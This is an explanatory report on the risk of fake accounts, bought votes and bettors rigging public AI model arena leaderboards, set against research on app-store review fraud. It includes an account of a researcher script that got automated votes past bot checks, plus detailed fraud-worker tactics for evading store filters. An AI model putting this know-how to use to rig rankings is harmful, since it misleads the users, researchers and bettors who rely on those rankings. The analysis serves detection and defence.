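# Fake accounts and bought votes in public AI model arenas, judged against app-store ranking fraud

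## How arenas and app stores turn public opinion into a ranking

A public AI model arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a question or task, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site uses many thousands of these choices to score each model and rank it in a public table. The best-known is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It keeps separate tables for text, code, images, video, web search and other uses.

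Because anyone can vote, a person who controls many accounts, or who pays other people to vote as instructed, can try to lift a model above its true place. App stores have had this problem for much longer. Developers buy ratings, reviews and installs to move their apps up the search results, a practice called ranking fraud, and researchers were collecting data on it by 2014. How much arena operators can learn from that record depends on how similarly the two systems work.

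### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arenas call a comparison of two anonymous models on one prompt a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the process. The visitor enters a prompt, sees two answers, and can vote at once or keep questioning the same two models first. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt.

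Arena shows the models' names only after a visitor has voted. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings, so Arena leaves out votes from its Side by Side mode, in which visitors choose two models by name. Someone who wants to help a particular model therefore has to wait until the site happens to pick it, and then work out which of the two answers came from that model.

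Some newer votes come from people who did not set out to judge anything. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its direct-chat sessions, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes have counted since 12 May. They introduced two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical fit to avoid crediting these advantages to the models themselves.

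### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each contestant i a single number, its strength θᵢ. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, write the probability that a voter prefers i to j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

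The probability that i wins depends only on the difference between the two strengths. It is one half when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as i's strength rises further above the other's.

The arena cannot observe the strengths directly, so it infers them from the votes. For any set of strengths, each vote adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. An upset therefore adds much more than a win by the favourite. The arena publishes the strengths with the smallest total penalty, which are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength would change no prediction, so the arena sets one model's strength to zero and measures the others against it.

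Setting the derivative of the total penalty to zero shows that, in the plain version without extra terms or weights, each model's number of wins equals the number the formula expects against the opponents it met. A false win upsets that balance, and the fit restores it by raising the winner's strength and lowering the loser's. Their other opponents' scores also shift slightly, because all the strengths depend on one another. Every arena vote for one model also counts against another, whereas a five-star rating for one app leaves a rival's average unchanged.

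Arenas usually publish the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, with base 10 and a divisor of 400. If d is the gap between two published scores,

P(higher-rated model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

One unit of θ is then about 174 points. A model rated 10 points higher than another wins 51.4% of their battles, and one rated 100 points higher wins 64.0%. If the two models only ever met each other, a ten-point lead would mean 514 wins to 486 in a thousand battles, and changing 14 votes would erase it. The calculation is harder on a real leaderboard, which fits many models at once, but small gaps in score still represent very small majorities.

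Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models with few votes are not at a disadvantage beside models with many. A vote in a rare pairing therefore moves the fit more than a vote in a common one. The change also widened the confidence intervals around the scores and produced more ties. Arena now shows each model's score, margin of error and number of votes beside its rank, along with its "rank spread", the range of places that the confidence interval allows. A careful reader would already discount a bought gain of one place within that spread, but plenty of readers will look only at the rank.

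### Arena's published rules

Arena's main explanation of how it runs its leaderboard is a policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be available to the public in some form, for instance through downloadable weights or a paid API. Arena lists the model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

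Companies can also test one or more variants of an unreleased model under code names and receive the results privately. If a company later releases such a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

For choosing who fights whom, the policy sets a few constraints and leaves Arena some discretion:

- Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between publicly available models only.
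- A public model's chance of appearing is typically uniform. Arena adjusts it for "leaderboard integrity and user experience", for example by drawing new and leading models more often.

Drawing new and leading models more often matters for fraud because their makers have the most to gain from a few extra points. A voter waiting for one of these models will also meet it sooner than if all models were drawn equally often.

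Arena has released the code that computes the ranking and publishes a fraction of its data. It argues in its policy that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. According to the FAQ, the released data consists of prompt text, voting outcomes and model pairings, without full conversation logs. The FAQ does not list voter identifiers. An outsider can use the listed fields to refit the scores and test how sensitive they are, but cannot tell whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people or from one.

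The policy page does not cover vote limits, login or fraud detection. Other Arena pages, some older than the policy and some newer, provide some of this information.

Arena's contract with its users is the strictest of them. The *Terms of Use Agreement* of February 2026 forbids "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", bars anyone from paying or accepting compensation for a vote, bans automated access, and limits each person to one account. Yet Arena's FAQ invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like, and Arena doesn't say how many would be excessive. The rules give Arena grounds to close a cheater's account but don't help it detect cheating.

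According to Arena's sign-up instructions of April 2026, people can use the site without an account. Direct chat, Side by Side and the image and video arenas require one, but ordinary text battles are not listed among the features that do. To create an account, users log in with Google or confirm an email address through a link, and Arena refuses temporary addresses. Logged-in users get higher rate limits, which cap how much one user can do in a given period.

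Arena's descriptions of its caps do not show how many votes one account can cast in a day. In March 2026 Arena described limits for each model and separate limits on chats overall, but gave no numbers. In June it introduced a daily usage limit for all users as part of a move to a single system of credits. In August it explained that battles in the text and code arenas do not use up the daily credits, so the best-documented limit does not restrict the votes that feed the text leaderboard. The older limits may still apply to battles.

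The changelog gives the fullest account of fraud detection. In July 2025 Arena strengthened two filters. One keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most repeated prompts and discards around 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tried to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 Arena added a filter that drops votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Arena did not give the test, the threshold or the number of votes removed. The stated aim was to remove arbitrary votes, which come from people who are not really judging the answers. Arena did not claim to catch paid voters who always favour one model but otherwise vote sensibly. Its *Product Changelog* has no entry on voter login, vote limits or fraud detection up to late October 2026.

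Arena may well run undisclosed checks, since cheats could stay just below a published threshold. But outsiders cannot determine from the published rules how many votes one determined person could get counted.

Arenas can be less open than this. TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech models by letting visitors compare two voices, requires voters to have an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that is at least 30 days old. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, a vote also affects the public ratings only if the voter uses a line of text from the site's own pool without editing it. Arenas that let people vote without an account presumably do so to get more votes and a wider range of prompts.

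### What moves an app up a store

App stores rank apps on several factors. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists the number and quality of ratings and reviews, downloads, the launch date, and how well the app's title, keywords and description match the search. Google ranks apps in its Play store on ratings, reviews, downloads and other factors, and treats the weights as proprietary. A developer who buys five-star ratings is therefore influencing one factor without knowing how much it counts. An arena's ranking method is public and based mainly on votes, which makes it easier for outsiders to check and for cheats to plan how to manipulate it.

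The stores also require more of a reviewer. In *FairPlay*, a study of fraud and malware on Google Play, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2017) report that a reviewer needs a Google account, a mobile device registered to that account, and an installation of the app on that device. They argue that this makes valid accounts expensive enough for fraudsters to reuse them from job to job, so the same groups of accounts review many apps. Their detection system relies partly on finding those groups.

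Google's *How to rate & review apps, games & books* limits ratings to apps the user has downloaded and installed, and excludes work and school accounts. Apple also confirms that the user has downloaded the app before it publishes a rating or review, and it bans paid reviews.

An app review leaves more information than an arena vote does. On Google Play, a review is public and shows the reviewer's name and picture. The app's developer can also see the reviewer's language, country and device model, according to Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store*. Many reviews include written text, which an investigator can compare with other reviews. An arena vote also comes with text, the voter's prompt, but the prompt need not express an opinion about the models.

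### One person, many accounts

Both systems count accounts as a stand-in for people. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, named the attack that exploits this. In a Sybil attack, one party forges multiple identities so that the system counts it as many independent participants. Douceur was writing about networks of computers that store files or share work with no one in charge. He proved that such a network cannot, in general, ensure that identities are separate unless a trusted authority vouches for them.

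Without that authority, a system could set every newcomer a test that uses up some resource, such as a computing puzzle. But an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass the test a hundred times. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the attacker can pass any number of them by reusing the same machine.

Alternatively, the system could let accepted members vouch for new ones. If it requires q members to vouch for each newcomer, q dishonest members can admit as many fake ones as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if honest members test identities at different times. To prevent these attacks, all participants must have nearly equal resources, all tests must happen at once across the whole system, and the number of members required to vouch must exceed the number of dishonest members.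 Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

The theorem does not rule out limiting fake accounts in an arena, because the arena's operator could act as the trusted authority or rely on another one. Douceur's reasoning about resource tests still applies, however. Puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human and waits between votes are both tests of this kind. Because visitors arrive at different times, these tests make each extra identity take more time or effort but do not cap the number. A cap requires an authority that knows how many people are behind the accounts, and an email provider is a weak candidate. The app stores' requirement of a registered device looks stronger, but it is only as good as the link between devices and people.

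Douceur also showed how extra identities magnify the influence of a few cheats. If a ranking can tolerate 1% of its voters being fake, and each cheat runs ten accounts, it can tolerate only one cheat for every thousand participants.

How many votes 1% represents depends on the total, which complicates the comparison between arenas and stores. Apple (2026) processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 alone. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, written before the site's most recent name change, reported just over 3 million votes in total. It also reported tens of millions of battles, so most had ended without a vote.

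However, a cheat has to outweigh the opinions about one product, and an app can have fewer of those than a model. If 3 million votes were spread evenly over the 400 public models and 300 pre-release tests that LMArena reported, each would have about 8,600, since every vote compares two models. Rahman and colleagues collected 2.85 million reviews of 87,223 newly released apps over half a year in 2014 and 2015, an average of 33 per app. Popular apps have vastly more, but a new app may be easier to swamp than a model that has passed Arena's threshold of 1,000 votes.

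The table sets out the differences that decide how far experience with app stores applies to arenas. The middle column describes Arena's text battles.

| Difference | Arena | App stores | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The site draws both models | The reviewer goes straight to the chosen app | How much effort random drawing costs an attacker |
| Visibility of names | Hidden until after the vote | Visible throughout | Whether an attacker can identify the models anyway |
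| Written text | A prompt, which need not contain an opinion | Often a public review under the reviewer's name | How well detection works without review text |
| Device and purchase records | Site open without login; an account needs only a Google login or an email address | Store account and a confirmed download; on Google Play also a registered device | How much cheaper a false voter becomes |
| Size of the electorate | Over 3 million votes by LMArena's count; at least 1,000 for a listed model | Over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews at Apple in 2025; an average of 33 reviews per new app in the Google Play sample | How many false votes it takes to change a rank |

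## Who would pay for votes, and what is known to have happened

Faking votes takes money or time, so the amount of fraud to expect in an arena depends on what a higher rank is worth to the people who might buy one. Model makers are the obvious candidates, but their investors, rivals and fans also have reasons to care, as do people who bet on which model will come first.

### Arena's size and finances

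Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by its law firm. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The valuation comes from *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The report also puts Arena's annualised revenue at $30 million in January and $100 million in June. Individuals use the site for free, and Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month. Since September 2025 it has sold AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance, based on its users' feedback.

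When it announced the January funding, LMArena (2026) reported 50 million votes since the previous May, across text, images, video, search and web development. Its earlier total of just over 3 million is out of date, unless the company has changed what it counts as a vote. LMArena did not break the 50 million down by leaderboard, so the figure does not show how many votes a cheat would have to outweigh on any one leaderboard.

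### What a higher rank is worth

A high rank gives a laboratory advertising that seems to come from the public. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) points out that Google's chief scientist cited a model's performance on Arena as proof of a successful release. The paper also lists automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, whose makers defend them by showing that their results correlate with Arena's. A false rank could therefore also mislead researchers who use the leaderboard to check other tests.

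Nobody has published an estimate of what one place in the rankings is worth. A little-known laboratory probably has the most to gain from buying votes, because it has few other ways to convince customers that its model is good. A famous laboratory has other evidence and more reputation to lose. Investors have a similar motive to the little-known laboratory, since a good rank just before a funding round could raise the value of their stake. They could also pay for votes without telling the company.

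A rival can gain by pushing a competitor down the rankings. Every arena vote for one model counts against another, so the rival can vote for whichever model faces the competitor, even in battles that don't include its own model. Fans gain no money but don't need to be paid, and they are real people with ordinary accounts. A fan who recognises a favourite model's style may believe its answer is better, so loyal voting is hard to distinguish from honest preference.

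App developers have a more direct reason to buy ratings, because a higher place in a store's search results puts the app in front of people who can install it at once. Arena's visitors don't choose a model by its rank when they enter a battle, so a model's developer has to benefit through press coverage, customers and investors. Vote sellers also have fewer possible customers, because there are far fewer models than apps. The app-store record is good evidence that people will pay for a rank, but weaker evidence that an arena will attract a lasting trade in votes.

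### Betting on the leaderboard

Prediction markets also give people with no connection to any AI company a reason to buy votes. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract's price, between 1 and 99 cents, roughly reflects how likely traders think the event is.

Some of these markets settle on Arena's leaderboard. On Kalshi, a US exchange, trading in a market on the best AI at the end of 2025 had reached $8.1 million by late August that year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). On Polymarket, a competing platform, a market on which company would lead at the end of June 2026 had drawn $5 million and 7,380 traders by 20 May, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*. But a market with nearly identical rules for the end of 2026 had only $10,000 in trades and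 89 traders in June, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

These totals overstate what a cheat could win, because they count the same contract again each time it changes hands. The larger Polymarket total came from 127,002 transactions averaging about $39 each. Anyone placing a very large bet would probably push the price up while buying.

A bettor may need to move a score much less than a laboratory that wants a convincing lead, because contracts on which model ranks first pay in full on a lead of half a point. Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for such a contract, the exchange checks the leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. If two models share first place, the one with the higher score wins. Polymarket's June rules set the check at noon and also break ties by score, using unrounded values if necessary.

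The false lead doesn't have to last, either. Kalshi ignores any revision to the leaderboard after the contract expires, although it can review an outcome before paying. If Arena found and deleted the false votes the next day, the bettor could still keep the winnings. Another Kalshi contract pays if a company has the top-ranked model on any single day before the deadline, which lets a cheat choose the most favourable day. For contracts with fixed dates, an arena operator can look up the dates in advance and examine votes for the leading models before the market settles. For the Polymarket contracts, the relevant leaderboard is the one without style control, Arena's adjustment for the effect of an answer's length and formatting.

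Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* explains the bettor's reasoning. Castle sells bot detection and benefits if people take the threat seriously, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a bettor spends $25,000 on 125,000 contracts at 20 cents each, which pay $125,000 in total if the chosen company wins. If false votes raise the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the expected payout rises from $25,000 to $87,500. The extra $62,500 is the most the votes could be worth to this bettor, before allowing for fees, a rising price and the risk of getting caught.

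Kalshi's "position accountability level" is also $25,000 for each member on each model. On US futures exchanges, such a level is usually the point at which the exchange may question the trader, not an absolute limit. Someone placing a bet this large in a market the size of Polymarket's smaller one would find hardly anyone to take the other side.

An incident on a music chart shows how such a scheme could work. In late June 2026, streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by nearly 70% in a day, moving it from fourth to first on Spotify's daily US chart. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that Kalshi had a market of about $3 million on the month's most-streamed song. Traders had given "Earrings" a chance of about 2.5%, and a winning bet could return around 20 times the stake. Spotify blamed bots for many of the plays and removed about 500,000 streams,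 but Kalshi had already paid out. Castle acknowledges that nobody has publicly proved that a bettor ran the bots, and nothing suggests that Todd or his team took part.

US law bars exchanges from listing contracts that are susceptible to manipulation and requires them to be able to detect and investigate breaches of their rules, as Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains. Kalshi also bars anyone who can influence a contract's outcome from trading in it. Read literally, that rule would exclude every Arena voter, since each has a tiny influence. It plainly covers someone who buys votes to win a bet, but neither company can easily connect the bets on Kalshi to the votes on Arena unless they share information.

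### The record of attempts

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The statement appeared in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers who had warned Arena in August 2024 that the leaderboard could be manipulated and then worked with it on defences. They ran their attacks only in simulation.

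On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena site, extract the two answers each time and record a vote. They always chose "tie" to avoid contaminating the data. At the time, Arena used Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA to detect bots, and the researchers report that their program got past both. However, the January study describes reCAPTCHA as still being added, so the program may have faced an incomplete version.

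The test was small and is now two years old. It showed that the site accepted automated votes, but not that they survived Arena's later filtering. Tie votes also revealed little about whether Arena would have noticed a hundred votes for the same model. Arena's statement three months later doesn't contradict the test, because the researchers hadn't tried to change a rank.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that about 20% of the answers came from two models in the Yi-Lightning family, which their maker released two days later. They infer that Arena had early access to the models and was showing them more often to collect enough votes. A company that knows when its own model is being tested could exploit this by timing false votes for when the model appears most often.

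When Castle considered the threat to Arena again in 2026, after the Spotify case, it cited academic simulations and described a plausible motive, but reported no actual campaign. Neither Castle's account nor Arena's earlier statement contains a confirmed or alleged purchase of votes. There is good evidence that automated votes once got through, but no confirmed case of anyone buying a rank this way.

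That is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Honest voters disagree so often that a dishonest vote may not stand out. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on criteria such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five criteria. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. A cheat who asks open-ended questions can therefore vote for the same model repeatedly without any one vote looking wrong.

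Outsiders cannot easily check for false votes, because the fields Arena lists for its released data do not identify voters. Arena could also find and delete false votes without disclosing it. It has some commercial reason to keep quiet, since it sells evaluations on the strength of its reputation, but it has an equally strong reason to keep fraud out.

The Spotify bots attracted attention partly because the jump was enormous. A trader calculated that the odds of it happening by chance were about one in 77 octillion. Moving a model by a point or two in an arena would not produce a comparable spike.

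If successful fraud is likely to stay hidden, the absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that no rank has been bought. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a rank has been bought and a 90% chance that such fraud would go unreported. Hearing of no case should lower the first estimate only to about 18%.

### Cheaper routes for a laboratory

Laboratories can also raise their ranks without false votes, by using Arena's private tests to pick the version of a model that voters like best. In spring 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that a few companies had gained an unfair advantage this way. The paper's corresponding authors worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard. LMArena answered the criticism point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

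Private testing can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. Even if 50 versions are equally good, random variation in the votes will make one look best. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are known, a version's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. LMArena estimated the effect at around 11 points for the same number of tests and votes. It rejected the critics' figure of more than 100 points, which it said came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

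An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6% of battles against an otherwise equal opponent, which could change the order of closely matched models. LMArena is right that fresh votes reduce this advantage, but the speed depends on how many arrive. If Arena pools the old votes with the new, an 11-point error based on 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 points after another 2,000 votes, and to 1 point after another 30,000. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In this example, over half of the original error could remain when LMArena removed the label.

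The critics also reported that the same model received different scores when submitted twice. LMArena replied that the scores in the example, 1069 and 1054, were within the margins of error. That explains the inconsistency, but a company allowed to keep the better of two results can still benefit from random differences like this one.

The second way is to find a version that voters really prefer. Fresh votes won't remove this advantage, and LMArena does not think they should. It considers helping companies find their best models a good thing, and believes any large gain has to come from a real improvement. This is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena's voters. But a friendlier tone could raise a model's score without making it any more useful for accounting or medicine.

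The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4, which appeared on Arena in April 2025 as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, announced that it would add the Hugging Face version, and changed its policies.

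This required no fake accounts. Even if every vote was honest and the score was accurate for the model voters saw, it could still have misled people about the model they could download. Account checks and vote filters cannot prevent this, so an arena has to make sure that the model it tests is the one the public can use.

Training on Arena's own data may also help. The critics reported a 112% gain from doing so, but LMArena objected that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge. The objection is fair, since a gain on that test doesn't translate into the same gain in votes. However, Arena-Hard's makers promote it as tracking Arena's rankings, so the result still gives some reason to think the data would help.

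LMArena denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025. That policy still favours companies that can afford to build dozens of versions. They have less reason to commit fraud, because tuning and private testing improve their rank through work they would largely do anyway, with little risk of scandal if they disclose it. A small laboratory without those resources has a stronger reason to consider buying votes, and a bettor or rival cannot use tuning or private testing at all.

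### What a caught buyer risks

Arena can close the accounts involved and discard their votes. A fan or a hired voter may face no other penalty. A laboratory could also lose its model's place in the ranking and suffer a public rebuke, as Meta did, which might hurt it more than the rank helped.

Punishing a laboratory requires evidence that it paid for the votes, because a fan, an investor or a bettor could have bought them without its knowledge. If Arena removed every model that received suspicious votes, a laboratory could get a rival's model removed by buying obviously fake votes for it. Arena can safely discard votes on weaker evidence than it needs to remove a model.

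Bettors who rig Arena face a different kind of risk. In Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams*, Ashley Ebersole, a former senior lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggests that the bots may have involved a federal crime. Rigging Arena to win a bet could raise similar legal questions, and it would also break Kalshi's rule against trading on an outcome one can influence.

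The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, looks like the closest legal match for bought votes. It forbids businesses to create or sell reviews by people who do not exist or have not used the product, or to buy such reviews of their own products when they know or should know the reviews are false. It also forbids them to pay for reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion, positive or negative. The rule covers ratings without text, so it applies to bought five-star ratings in an app store.

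Arena votes fit the rule's definition less clearly. The rule defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business, published on a site that exists at least partly to receive and display such evaluations. A voter evaluates two products, and a vote cast by a script is passed off as a person's. But the voter doesn't know which products they are, and the arena displays a score calculated from everyone's votes without publishing each vote as a review. A regulator could argue that a vote is a rating in another form, while a defendant could reply that no individual evaluation was published.

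If the rule does cover votes, the ban on paying for a particular opinion would be its most useful part. It could apply to a company that pays real people to favour its model, or that pays for votes against a rival. Because the rule applies to businesses, it probably wouldn't cover fans acting on their own. It might not cover a private bettor either, though it could still cover the firm that sold the votes.

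A laboratory that advertises a rank it knows it bought would itself be making a false claim. US law prohibits deceptive advertising whether or not a vote counts as a review.

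## How fake reviews and installs are produced for app stores

Nobody has documented a trade in arena votes, so the closest evidence on how such a trade might work comes from app stores. Researchers have interviewed people who post fake app reviews, posed as customers to question sellers, and bought installs for their own app.

Fake reviews and installs reach a store in three ways. Scripts produce some of them automatically. Fraud workers produce others by hand, each using dozens or even thousands of accounts. Sellers also pay real users to leave a single review or install an app once from their own accounts, so that the activity looks honest. Many sellers combine these methods, but the difference matters to an arena operator because a check that stops scripts may not stop a real person.

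### From developer to reviewer

Martens and Maalej found 43 sellers of fake reviews by searching the web in April 2017 (*Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, 2019). Of these, 34 took money from developers. The other nine ran exchanges, where developers earn credits by reviewing one another's apps and spend them on reviews of their own apps. Some exchanges also pay people who have no app to promote, typically $0.20 to $1.50 per review.

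The developer names the app, says whether the reviews should be positive or negative, and can supply keywords or the whole text. The seller passes the request to reviewers through its website or, in at least five cases, private Telegram or Slack channels. A reviewer posts the review, uploads a screenshot as proof, and gets paid if the review follows the instructions and appears in the store.

Martens and Maalej also sent the 34 paid sellers a questionnaire disguised as a customer's enquiry, and 11 replied. All 11 sold positive reviews, and six also sold negative ones, which a developer could use against a competitor. They said people, not software, wrote the reviews. Five of the ten who answered a question about guarantees promised to replace any review the store deleted.

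The table gives the averages of the sellers' lowest and highest prices per item.

| Purchase | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Review with text | $3.41–4.24 | $1.73–2.14 |
| Rating without text | $1.50–2.00 | $0.76–0.83 |
| Install | $0.48–0.55 | $0.33–0.40 |

A rating cost less than half as much as a written review, although only two sellers offered ratings on Apple's store. Martens and Maalej point out that even these prices were high compared with those for fake Twitter followers, which cost $4 per 10,000. They suggest that strict moderation forced sellers of app reviews to use people, while software could supply the followers.

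Later evidence doesn't show that reviews have become much cheaper. Sellers in Facebook groups offered an undercover researcher five-star reviews for as little as £1.70 ($2), according to Which?'s *Apple App store and Google Play flooded with fake reviews*, an undated investigation that cites figures for 2022. The lowest price was close to the average Google Play price in 2017.

More recent prices are available for related services. Tubefilter's *So, theoretically, how much does it cost to buy fake views, followers* reports a survey by the security company Surfshark that found 1,000 fake YouTube views cost $6.70 and 1,000 positive comments cost $93. According to the University of Cambridge, passing a website's text-message check in the United States cost an average of $0.26 in the year to July 2025.

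Job advertisements are a poor guide to prices because some of them are scams. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, describes recruiters who offer first payments of $3 to $15 for supposed app-store promotion. The victim only has to send back a screenshot of an app's page, which does not promote the app. The recruiters pay to win the victim's trust before a larger fraud.

### Workers with many accounts

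The fullest account of the people who post the reviews comes from Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues, in *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* (2019). They contacted 560 fraud workers through Facebook groups and freelancing sites. To qualify for an interview, a worker needed at least 100 Google Play accounts, a year's experience and 100 completed jobs. Of the 72 who replied, 25 qualified, and 18 of those agreed to take part. All 18 were men aged 19 to 29, and 13 lived in Bangladesh.

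Five of the workers operated alone, and the rest worked in teams of ten or more, some of which had offices. The more organised teams had managers who dealt with developers, administrators who handed out and checked the work, and people who created new accounts. The workers charged between $0.50 and $6 per review, or $2.16 on average. In two teams, the person who posted the review received $0.40.

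The next table shows what each worker said he controlled or could call on. Remote devices belong to helpers whom the worker recruited online.

| Worker | Team size | Fake accounts | Real users' accounts | Own devices | Remote devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P13 | 13 | 80,000 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| P1 | 40 | 15,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| P7 | 50 | 3,000 | not given | 1,000 | 0 |
| P3 | 195 | 1,500 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
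| P6 | 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| P16 | 50 | 500 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| P10 | 30 | 450 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| P2 | 12 | 300 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| P15 | 10 | 300 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| P8 | 35 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| P11 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 45 | 200 |
| P18 | 1 | 30 | 500 | 30 | 500 |
| P4 | 150 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| P14 | 34 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| P17 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| P12 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
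| P9 | 15 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 450 |
| P5 | 12 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The researchers could not verify these numbers, and people looking for work have reason to exaggerate. Excluding P13's 80,000 accounts, the others claimed about 23,000 fake accounts and about 23,000 real ones.

Eight of the ten workers who had their own devices had no more than eight accounts per device. Google's rule that a reviewer needs a registered device therefore added only a fraction of a phone's price to the cost of each fake account. The researchers also confirmed workers' reports that several accounts on one device could review the same app, and that a reviewer did not have to finish installing the app. Google may have fixed both weaknesses since 2019.

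Another 39 workers each revealed at least 15 of their accounts, 1,164 in all, which had posted 21,767 reviews of 6,362 apps. The workers chose which accounts to reveal, so the sample may not represent all the accounts they ran, but the researchers could still use it to compare fraud workers' statements with their activity.

Most of the men interviewed recommended posting two or three reviews a day for an app, and more for popular apps, where extra reviews stand out less. One said he started with about one a day and reached three or four only after the first 150 reviews. Twelve had seen campaigns of up to six months, and the other six had seen longer ones, up to a year and a half. Activity on the workers' accounts partly matches this advice. Nine of the 39 workers left an average of eight or nine hours between reviews of the same app on the same day, but many others posted in bursts.

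Of the 39 workers, 25 had used at least half of their revealed accounts to review the same sets of apps, and one had used nearly all of his 15 accounts on 40 apps, mostly in the same order. Detection systems such as FairPlay look for this kind of overlap, so they would have had much more trouble with the other 14 workers, who showed weaker patterns.

All 18 men interviewed had lost reviews to Google's filters. Most estimated their losses at below 5%, though four said 10–20%. By May 2019, 120 of the 1,164 accounts that workers had revealed were closed, and 65 of those belonged to two workers. Most of the 39 workers who had revealed accounts still had all of them.

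Workers can't see why Google deletes a review, so they guess at the reasons and adjust. They open the app before reviewing it, keep it installed for days afterwards, and mix in a few lower ratings. At least one team replaces deleted reviews for free for the first five to seven days.

Six of the men had taken jobs that required a new account for every review. Some believed that such accounts had too little history for Google to judge. Two of the six charged $8 and $10 for such a review, roughly four times the average price. If a store could force every fraud worker to use each account only once, fraud would become far more expensive. An arena would gain less from doing the same because its accounts are easier to create.

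### Real people paid for a single act

Half of the 18 men also recruited real users or belonged to groups of them. P4's company organised 15,000 real users through WhatsApp and Facebook groups. P4 said he didn't need to simulate ordinary behaviour because "the real users' behaviors serve the purpose of authenticity."

Oak and Shafiq (2024), in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, surveyed 74 people who arranged or wrote paid reviews on Amazon. A seller hires an agent, who finds a customer willing to buy the product and give it five stars. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the customer and pays the agent an average commission of $4.42.

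The agents lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh, and most earned a large part of their income from commissions. The reviewers lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and all had university degrees. They occasionally wrote a review to get a free vacuum cleaner or desk. They were real customers who had made real purchases, so their accounts would pass an identity or purchase check.

They also tried to look like ordinary shoppers. Eleven reviewers said they gave bad reviews to products they had bought for themselves, even good ones, so that their profiles would not be all praise. This lowered the ratings of sellers who had nothing to do with the scheme.

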